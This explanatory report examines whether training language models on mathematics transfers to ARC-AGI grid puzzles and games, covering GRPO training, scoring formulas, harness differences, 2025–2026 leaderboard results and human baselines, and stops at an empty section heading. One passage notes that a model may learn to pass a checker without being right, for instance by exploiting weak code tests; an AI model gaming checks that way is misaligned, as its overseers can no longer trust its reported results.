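# Does skill in mathematics transfer to simple abstract puzzles? Narrow training and generalisation in AI models

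## Mathematics benchmarks, abstract puzzles and how reasoning models are trained

Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another, as when practising algebra makes a student better at physics. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers (their parameters, or weights) until they predict text well. Developers have trained these models heavily on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill transfers to other kinds of reasoning.

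The disagreement sharpened in 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits the Olympiad result to reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In May of that year, the best released models solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2, although *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public had solved each puzzle. The low scores did not last. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the puzzles, released a third and quite different set in March 2026, leading models again started low, at below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under one test set-up and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's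 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Any account of transfer has to explain both the gap between mathematics and puzzle scores and how quickly it closed.

### What a mathematics benchmark asks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The mathematics benchmarks that recur in research on reasoning models mostly take their problems from contests for school pupils. They include AIME, an American qualifying examination for the olympiad; MATH500, a selection of 500 contest problems; and OlympiadBench, which is harder. An invented problem in the same style is to count the positive integers n below 1,000 for which n(n + 1) is divisible by 30. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so only the factors 3 and 5 matter. So n must leave remainder 0 or 2 when divided by 3, and 0 or 4 when divided by 5. Four values in every run of fifteen do so, and the total is 266.

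A program can mark the answer just by finding the final number in the response and comparing it with 266. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) say that mathematics became the usual stand-in for general reasoning because its problems are well posed, its solutions are unambiguous, and its answers are often a single number or expression.

However, grading only the final answer gives full marks to a model that guessed 266 or made two errors that happened to cancel. The olympiad itself requires proofs, and human graders have to read them unless the proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step.

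### Coloured grids and unexplained games

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first set of grid puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new input grid and produce every cell of the output. Grids go up to 30 rows by 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and the solver has two attempts. People see the grids as coloured squares, but a language model usually receives them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

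Here is a small invented puzzle in that form, with 0 for the background.

```
Example 1     Example 2     Example 3     Test

0 0 0 0 2     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 0 0     0 0 5 5 0     1 0 0 0 0     0 6 6 6 0
0 3 0 0 0     0 0 5 5 0     1 1 1 0 0     0 0 6 0 0
0 0 0 0 0     4 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 8     1 0 0 0 0

becomes       becomes       becomes       becomes

0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
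0 2 2 0 0     0 0 4 4 0     8 0 0 0 0         ?
0 2 0 0 0     0 0 4 4 0     8 8 8 0 0
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
```

In the first example, a shape changes from colour 3 to colour 2 and a lone cell disappears. Several rules could explain this: 3 always becomes 2, the shape takes the colour of the top right corner, every colour number drops by one, or the shape takes the colour of the lone cell. In the second example, 5 becomes 4 and the top right corner is empty, which rules out the first two rules but still fits "drop by one". Only the third example, where 1 becomes 8, rules that out. The lone-cell rule fits all three examples, so the answer to the test is the same T-shape in colour 1 with the lone cell removed. A solver who had settled on "drop by one" after two examples would have drawn the right shape in colour 5 and scored nothing.

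Solving the puzzle requires some basic notions about the world but no schooling. The solver must treat touching cells of one colour as a single object, tell one cell from several, and recognise a shape after it has changed colour. Psychologists call such notions Core Knowledge, which covers objects that persist and move, small numbers, basic geometry such as symmetry and inside versus outside, and agents that pursue goals. Children typically have these notions before the age of four, and the ARC puzzles are supposed to require no other knowledge, such as language or facts.

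ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but makes the puzzles harder by combining rules. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver cannot work out the last step without carrying out all the earlier ones. Chollet and colleagues also wanted puzzles that are hard to solve by brute force. They report that in the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best single entry solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by having a computer try enormous numbers of candidate programs.

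ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), drops the example pairs. Its tasks are small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game code-named ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to an object that it must match. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the symbol has to go through various transformations on the way. A new player has to press keys and watch to find out what moves, what changes the symbol and what ends the level. Later levels build on earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person, so blind trial and error scores low even when it succeeds, which happens about once in 355 tries on the easy first level of ls20.

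Who has seen the tasks also matters. Anyone can download the public sets. Semi-private tasks go only to the models being tested, but they pass through the model providers' servers and could leak. The Foundation runs its competitions on fully private tasks, but repeated scoring can reveal information about even these. Every ARC-AGI-1 competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 scores on them were released over those years, each giving competitors a small hint about the tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private ones. It deliberately made the games in both private sets harder than the public ones and different from them.

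A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model in any test. The harness determines what the model receives each turn, what carries over to the next turn and which tools are available. The official prompt for ARC-AGI-3 at its release told the model little more than that it was playing a game and should win. The harness in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) provides much more information, including that later levels usually extend earlier mechanics, that the game is deterministic and that a reset uses up an action. It also includes a helper program that turns the grid of characters into a picture. This help can spare a player some exploration, though it doesn't solve the game. The two Astra scores also come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, whereas the Provider Adapter harness also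 preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

### How a reasoning model comes about

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model can continue a mathematical argument, but it has not yet been trained to finish one correctly. Developers have two main ways to train it to do so.

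Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce worked solutions written by people or another model. It uses the same next-token prediction as before, on narrower data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers, a program checks them, and training adjusts the model towards those that pass. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which used a checking function in place of the reward model, a second network that earlier methods had used to score answers. Huan and colleagues ran both methods on the same mathematics problems. Their SFT model learned from a larger model's full solutions, filtered to keep only those with a correct final answer. Their RLVR model was trained with only the problems and the answer key.

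The commonest algorithm for RLVR in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take the divisibility problem from above. The model writes eight answers to it, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The checker gives 1 to every answer that ends in 266 and 0 to the rest. Suppose two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO then gives every answer a weight, called its advantage:

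advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Apart from rounding, the two positive advantages and six negative ones sum to zero. Every token in an answer takes on that answer's advantage, so the update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers and lowers it for those in the six wrong ones. To keep the update small, the algorithm removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

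The group takes over a job for which older methods needed a separate network, namely estimating how good an answer one should expect on this problem. How much a problem contributes therefore depends on how often the model already solves it:

| Right answers out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
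| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success counts for a lot, though whether it should is disputed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation favours problems on which nearly all answers get the same score. It adds that a 2025 proposal would drop the division for this reason, but that doing so would give less weight to hard problems with a few lucky successes.

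The top and bottom rows matter more for transfer. When all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the answers provide no training signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out for tasks that are too hard or too easy. So a single step of GRPO can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. Over thousands of steps, the model may still become able to solve a problem because practice on other problems has changed it. That would itself be transfer, though only between similar problems.

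The training method is not specific to mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists program code, formal logic, factual questions and games among the fields where a program can check answers. It also warns that a model may learn to pass the check without being right, for instance by exploiting weak tests of code. Grid puzzles have checkable answers too, so a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of them, then train on the verified solutions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation says it suspects that something similar has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". If so, puzzle scores could have risen without any transfer from mathematics.

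### Near and far transfer, and what skill is evidence of

Transfer is near when the tasks resemble each other, as contest algebra and contest geometry do, and far when they have little in common on the surface, as with contest algebra and coloured grids. Transfer is negative when training on one task makes a model worse at another. Nobody has a precise way to measure the distance between tasks, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement. For example, the puzzle with the lone cell involves counting and eliminating hypotheses, and a mathematician could fairly say that this is similar to mathematics.

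Huan and colleagues measure transfer by sorting benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science questions, planning) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. They calculate the average relative gain over the base model for each group, then divide each gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics and multiply by 100. A model that improves by 80% in mathematics and by 20% in other reasoning has a Transferability Index of 25. If its other reasoning had become worse, the index would be negative. Because the gains are relative, a rise from 10 to 20 points counts as much as one from 40 to 80, so a benchmark on which the base model did badly can dominate the average.

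The ARC puzzles are based on a distinction in Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, between skill at a task and the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The paper reserves the word "intelligence" for the efficiency, because skill depends heavily on what a system already knows and how much it has practised. ARC Prize still argues that developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can "buy" skill, so that the score hides how well the system generalises by itself. For example, two programs might play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. Their tournament results would not show the difference, but most people would expect the first program to do better if both had to learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon. Chollet's formal definition therefore accounts for prior knowledge, experience, the range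 of tasks and how far each task lies from what the system has met before.

On this view, an olympiad medal won after training on a huge stock of contest problems is weak evidence of general ability. It isn't evidence against general ability either, since a system trained this way could still have it. The argument applies equally to the puzzles, because training on millions of look-alike grids produces skill at grids. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. For the question of transfer, it is enough to accept the weaker claim that a score means little until one knows what went into the training.

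### What each kind of evidence can establish

Released models' scores show that a gap existed on a given date and later shrank, and they cover the strongest systems. But companies seldom publish what they trained on, so a higher puzzle score may come from training on mathematics, practice on puzzles, a larger base model or a better harness. Tests on people are needed to show whether the puzzles are easy without preparation, and for whom, because otherwise only the designers' opinion supports calling them simple.

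Training experiments come closest to measuring transfer as defined above. A researcher tests a model on something other than mathematics, trains it on mathematics alone, then tests it again, so the cause of any change is known. The drawback is their small scale. Huan and colleagues used a model with 14 billion parameters and a modest set of problems, and their result may not hold for the largest systems. Other experiments keep the model the same and change the test, for example by replacing digits with pictures or adding a memory. If the score jumps, the model had more ability than the first test brought out. The earlier failure was then at least partly due to the set-up, though the source of the ability remains unknown.

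Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, can show whether the model found the right rule, which a score for the final answer does not measure. A model may produce the correct grid from a rule that only happens to fit, such as "drop by one" after two examples, or state the right rule and then make a mistake drawing the output. Traces need careful reading, though, because the written steps may not be the computation that produced the answer.

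## What released models scored in mathematics and on puzzles

In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 and reported that it had correctly answered 88.9% of the questions on that year's AIME, the American olympiad qualifier. The ARC Prize Foundation tested o3 on ARC-AGI-2 at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works before it answers, and o3 solved 3.0% of the puzzles. This is the clearest early case of the gap between mathematics and puzzle scores because both results come from the same model, although OpenAI had run the mathematics test at high effort.

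The better-known but looser comparison is from July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The best verified score that month on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 was about 16%, but it belonged to a different model, xAI's Grok 4. Neither olympiad system was on general release at the time. These results show how far the field had got on each kind of task, but not how the medal-winning systems would have scored on ARC-AGI-2.

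| Date | Mathematics | Puzzles | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | o3: 88.9% on AIME 2025 | o3: 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | Yes |
| July 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind: olympiad gold standard | Grok 4: about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 | **No** |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Yes |
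| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: the same proof | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 | **No** |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Yes |
| November–December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon: proof of the three-dimensional Hadwiger covering conjecture | Gemini 4 Carbon: 99.1% on ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Yes |

By 2026 the mathematics column contains research-level problems instead of school contests. The cycle double cover conjecture, open since the 1970s, states that any network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of research-grade problems maintained by the institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the model's score on that level to 98% and describes the test as saturated.

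The last row is less well sourced. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), a Russian news report, credits the proof to researchers at Google Research and the University of Illinois who used Gemini 4 Carbon. The proof shows that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it. According to the report, the AI found the proof with minimal human involvement, and a second system based on the same model wrote it out in Lean.

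The contrast in the middle rows is as sharp as it was for o3. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the 7.8% score scandalous in both directions. It was about twenty times the score of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, but a model that worked on open problems in mathematics still failed at games he thought he and his readers could beat fairly easily.

However, the table omits GPT-5.6's high scores on other abstract puzzles, which matter for transfer. ARC Prize's *Results*, the Foundation's list of scores by model, gives GPT-5.6 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The next table adds other models with the same pattern.

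| Model | Listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Each of these models solved nearly all the older grid puzzles and most of the newer ones, but scored far lower on the games. A failure of mathematical skill to transfer to puzzles doesn't fully explain the 2026 scores, because the grids should then have stayed hard too. The drop from grids to games also needs explaining. Either skill at grids didn't carry over to games, or the games require something that neither grids nor contest problems do, such as exploring and remembering over many turns.

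### What a score of 7.8% means

Alberto took 7.8% to mean that GPT-5.6 solved fewer than one game in ten. The ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a share of games solved, though. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, it compares the number of actions the AI needed on each level with the number a person needed, and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

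The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person took 10 actions to finish a level and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1% for the level. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

The same overall score can therefore come from different kinds of play. A model that finished every level but needed 3.58 times as many actions as the human player would score 7.8%, since 1/3.58² is about 0.078. A model that matched the human player on about 8% of the levels, after weighting, and failed the rest would get the same score. Results on the 25 public games suggest that GPT-5.6 was closer to the second case. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5, two weeks later, completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's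 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that this brought the total to six, so models had beaten only one of the 25 games before Opus 5. Alberto's reading was roughly right, although the score alone didn't support it.

Slow play alone cannot explain the low scores at launch. The Decoder reports that the Foundation planned to stop an AI once it had used five times as many actions as the human player. A level finished just before that limit still earns 1/5², or 4%. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37% overall. Even if it earned only 4% on each level it finished, it finished at most about 9% of them all, again after weighting.

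At the upper end, the formula can instead understate how many levels a model finishes. Astra's 62.7% could in principle come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human player, or from matching that player on five of every eight levels and failing the rest. Reading the score as "solves under two thirds of the games" may therefore underrate the model considerably.

These numbers aren't on the same scale as the mathematics scores. An AIME percentage is the share of short questions answered correctly. A proof of a conjecture is a single success, which a company announces when it happens, usually without saying how many other conjectures the model tried and failed to prove. The ARC scores cover every task in the set. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that when a model can't produce a complete set of outputs, the Foundation marks the missing tasks as wrong. It makes sense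 to compare ranks or dates, such as when each test stopped being hard for the best systems, but the 86-point difference between 88.9% and 3.0% doesn't measure the size of the gap.

### How long each gap lasted

A convenient threshold for "no longer hard" is 85%, the score that the ARC Prize competition set for its grand prize on ARC-AGI-2.

| Puzzle set | Launch | First past 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
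| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024: preview of o3, 87.5% with very heavy computing | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | By 23 April 2026: GPT-5.5, 85.0%, self-reported | About 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 25 March 2026 | 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | A little over five months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 25 March 2026 | Not reached by early December 2026; best 81.2% | More than eight months |

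The first row overstates how long a gap between mathematics and puzzles existed. In 2019, language models could do very little contest mathematics either, so there was no such gap yet. Good scores in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-1 came within months of each other, from the same reasoning models, which arrived in the second half of 2024. ARC Prize (2025) credits the benchmark with pinpointing their arrival.

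High scores took longer to become cheap and routine. The preview of o3 used far more computing for its highest score than the Foundation's rules allowed, and it scored 75.7% within those rules. In November 2025 the company Poetiq claimed results that suggested ARC-AGI-1 was effectively solved, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Poetiq's system wrapped models from OpenAI and Google in software that ran the code they wrote, checked it and fixed errors. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a verified score of 98.5%, and the Foundation lists nine later models with the same score. Those ten models range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

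The contrast with mathematics was clearest and lasted longest on ARC-AGI-2. The best released models scored about 3% in May 2025 and 16% in July, although AI models had already reached olympiad level in mathematics. When the 2025 competition closed in November, the best entry had reached 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, Chollet and colleagues report. The directory There's An AI For That lists OpenAI's own figure of 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about nine months after the olympiad medals. The Foundation lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 a month later.

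Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely changed for the first three months, then rose even faster. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok 4.20 scored 0%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to Alberto. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on 9 July, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

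Much of the press coverage exaggerated the last step. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a striking rise in eight weeks. The third gap therefore closed in five months on the Provider Adapter harness but remains partly open on the Standard one.

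### The ARC Prize 2026 results

*ARC Prize 2026*, a press report (Faisal, 2026), gives the main figures from the 2026 competition results that the Foundation announced on 4 December. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. In the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, a team called Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, but no team won the $700,000 grand prize. The two competitions had 8,466 teams in total, up from 1,455 in 2025.

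These achievements differ from the scores of released models. Competitors can spend only $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to the Foundation's leaderboard. All the winning systems can run offline, and the teams published their code. A run of Astra on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games cost $26,098 in the Standard harness, or roughly $475 per game, according to ARC Prize. The competition shows that by the end of 2026 people could solve ARC-AGI-2 cheaply with software built for the purpose. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the designers had a year or more to shape their systems around the format.

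The latest scores of released models depend on the harness, and the differences are large.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard harness figures for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Argon come from Faisal's report. The Foundation's list mixes the two set-ups in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. Its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 must come from the Provider Adapter harness, because Faisal gives the model's Standard score as 81.2%, the highest of any model on that harness. Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness but GPT-6.2 leads on the Provider Adapter harness, so either set of scores alone is weak evidence that one company's training generalises better than another's.

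Tufa Labs scored 72.56%, between the Standard scores of GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2. A score around 70% therefore no longer requires one of the largest commercial models. The result doesn't put the team ahead of OpenAI's model, though, because the competition uses different games and lets teams build any harness they like.

ARC-AGI-3 is still hard for most smaller or cheaper models. Of the nine models that the Foundation listed with an ARC-AGI-3 score between the start of October and 20 November 2026, four scored above 97% and the other five below 6%. The low group includes Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, with 0.17%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 0.42%, about where the best models stood in May. Both do reasonably well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with 61.8% and 57.5%.

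The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" by requiring new ideas, whereas the earlier sets could be solved by applying known ones. In the Nakanune.ru report, the Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov makes a similar distinction about mathematics, saying that AI systems have solved problems that people posed but have yet to show that they can pose their own.

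### Which scores rise together

If one general ability explained most test results, models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on the others. The Foundation's list allows a partial check, because it includes 19 models, dated July to November 2026, with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Models that ranked high on ARC-AGI-2's grids usually ranked high on ARC-AGI-3's games too. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation.

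The correlation is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks. Nine of the 19 models scored between 89% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, but their scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 7.8% to 100%, depending mainly on date. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in early July, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. On 2 September, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.0% and GPT-6 scored 99.95%. Every later model among the nine scored above 96%.

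The models may have become better at exploring unfamiliar situations over those weeks. Developers also had more time to prepare for a format that had been public since March, and the list began to include results from the Provider Adapter harness. The harness can't explain the whole difference in scores, because Argon's 49.8% in the Standard harness is more than six times GPT-5.6's score in that harness, even though GPT-5.6 did slightly better on ARC-AGI-2. Better exploration and more preparation both remain possible explanations, and these scores can't distinguish between them.

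Among the ten models that scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored above about 10% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 83.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 grids and 72.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. So every model that did well on the games also had a high grid score, but several models with high grid scores did badly on the games. One would expect this pattern if the games required everything the grids require and something more, but also if well-funded companies improved both scores at once for unrelated reasons.

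For mathematics, the calculation isn't possible with the pairs in the first table. Only four of them belong to a single model, and their mathematics results are an AIME score, a FrontierMath score and two proofs, which can't go on one axis. Even a longer series would be hard to interpret, because mathematics and puzzle scores both rose between 2025 and 2026, and any two quantities that rise over the same period correlate, whether or not one contributes to the other. It would be more telling to compare models released at about the same time and with similar computing, to see whether those trained on the most mathematics did best on new puzzles. Companies don't publish the figures needed for this comparison.

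Scores on a private test suggest that even "puzzle ability" may not be a single skill. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 describes Witness, a set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built and keeps private. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored about 30%, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. Opus 5 also improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, Kimi K3 is far behind the two models it tied with on Witness, with 60.4% against 89.2% for Fable 5 and 90.4% for Opus 5. If ARC scores measured a broad skill at working out unfamiliar rules, a similar test should have ranked these models similarly. One private benchmark is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with some of the gain being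 specific to the ARC formats.

Developers could settle part of this by describing their training, but they mostly don't. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder notes that the company developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained on similar games, though this doesn't show that it did. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Any of these could have raised the model's mathematics scores, its puzzle scores or both. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eighteenfold in about three months, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each possible cause contributed.

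The training of some small models, by contrast, is known in full. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, which the company trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and variations of them. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts each, and about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Although it was trained on no mathematics, it scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than o3, which could answer almost nine in ten AIME questions. The two ARC-AGI-2 scores aren't strictly comparable, because the 17% is for the public puzzles and o3's 3.0% is for the semi-private ones.

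## How people, including children, do on the same puzzles

ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed human scores of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. The online critique *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that these figures measure different things, so they don't show that people find the second set easier. The 98% is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task, out of an average of nine or ten who tried it. By this measure, a group of ten could score 100% even if each member solved only 60% of the tasks, as long as every task had at least two solvers.

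| Puzzle set | Did anyone solve each task? | How did the average person do? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | At least one of about ten people solved 98.8% of the public tasks | 76% on the public training tasks, 64% on the public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every task | About 60%, and perhaps 53% or less on the semi-private tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two people finished every game | 42% of plays of the public games ended with every level finished |

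Good evidence supports the claim that untrained people can solve these puzzles, but there is no version in which a typical person solves nearly all of them.

### The grid puzzles

The official human result for ARC-AGI-1 came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them. The Foundation has said nothing more about who they were. Chollet and colleagues later listed the lack of a proper human baseline as one of the set's weaknesses. An independent study, *H-ARC* (2024), gave the public tasks to 1,729 people recruited online, with three attempts at each task. For over 90% of the tasks, at least three of the roughly ten people assigned to each one solved it. But participants averaged 64% on the evaluation tasks.

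For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested 407 members of the public in person between November 2024 and May 2025. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 attempts at individual test grids succeeded, including attempts at candidate tasks that the designers later dropped. For the tasks they kept, the success rate was 66% over all attempts, or 75% when averaged by task.

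Neither figure is quite comparable to the models' scores, which come from the semi-private tasks. The critique of the baseline argues that the large and easier public training set raises the average. It estimates from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that about 4.8 people solved the typical semi-private task. That is 53% if nine people tried each task and 48% if ten did. The 60% in the table is the Foundation's own average. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* also quotes this figure, but it is unclear which tasks it covers.

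A lower human baseline changes when models caught up with people more than it changes the size of the original gap. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, far below any of these estimates. But GPT-5.2 had already reached 52.9% when the critique appeared, so models caught up with the average tester well before GPT-5.5 reached 85%.

The averages may also understate what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes in total, not a fixed number of tasks, so they could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle than by persisting with it. Some puzzles may also have more than one defensible answer, so even a perfect solver could sometimes miss the official one. However, the requirement that at least two testers solve each task lets in some tasks that most people can't do. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two out of ten testers will solve it.

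The word "simple" also needs qualifying. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people spend about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes on an average ARC-AGI-2 task. Chollet and colleagues give 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. By either figure, ARC-AGI-2 tasks require sustained thought, though no schooling.

The ARC-AGI-2 tests also give some evidence about transfer in people. The testers described their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and experience with puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between any of these and performance. If practice in mathematics helped much with grid puzzles, people with more of it should have done better. Even without transfer, we might expect them to do better, since people who reason well may be more likely to study mathematics. The result is only suggestive, because the testers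 rated themselves and the tests could have missed a small effect.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

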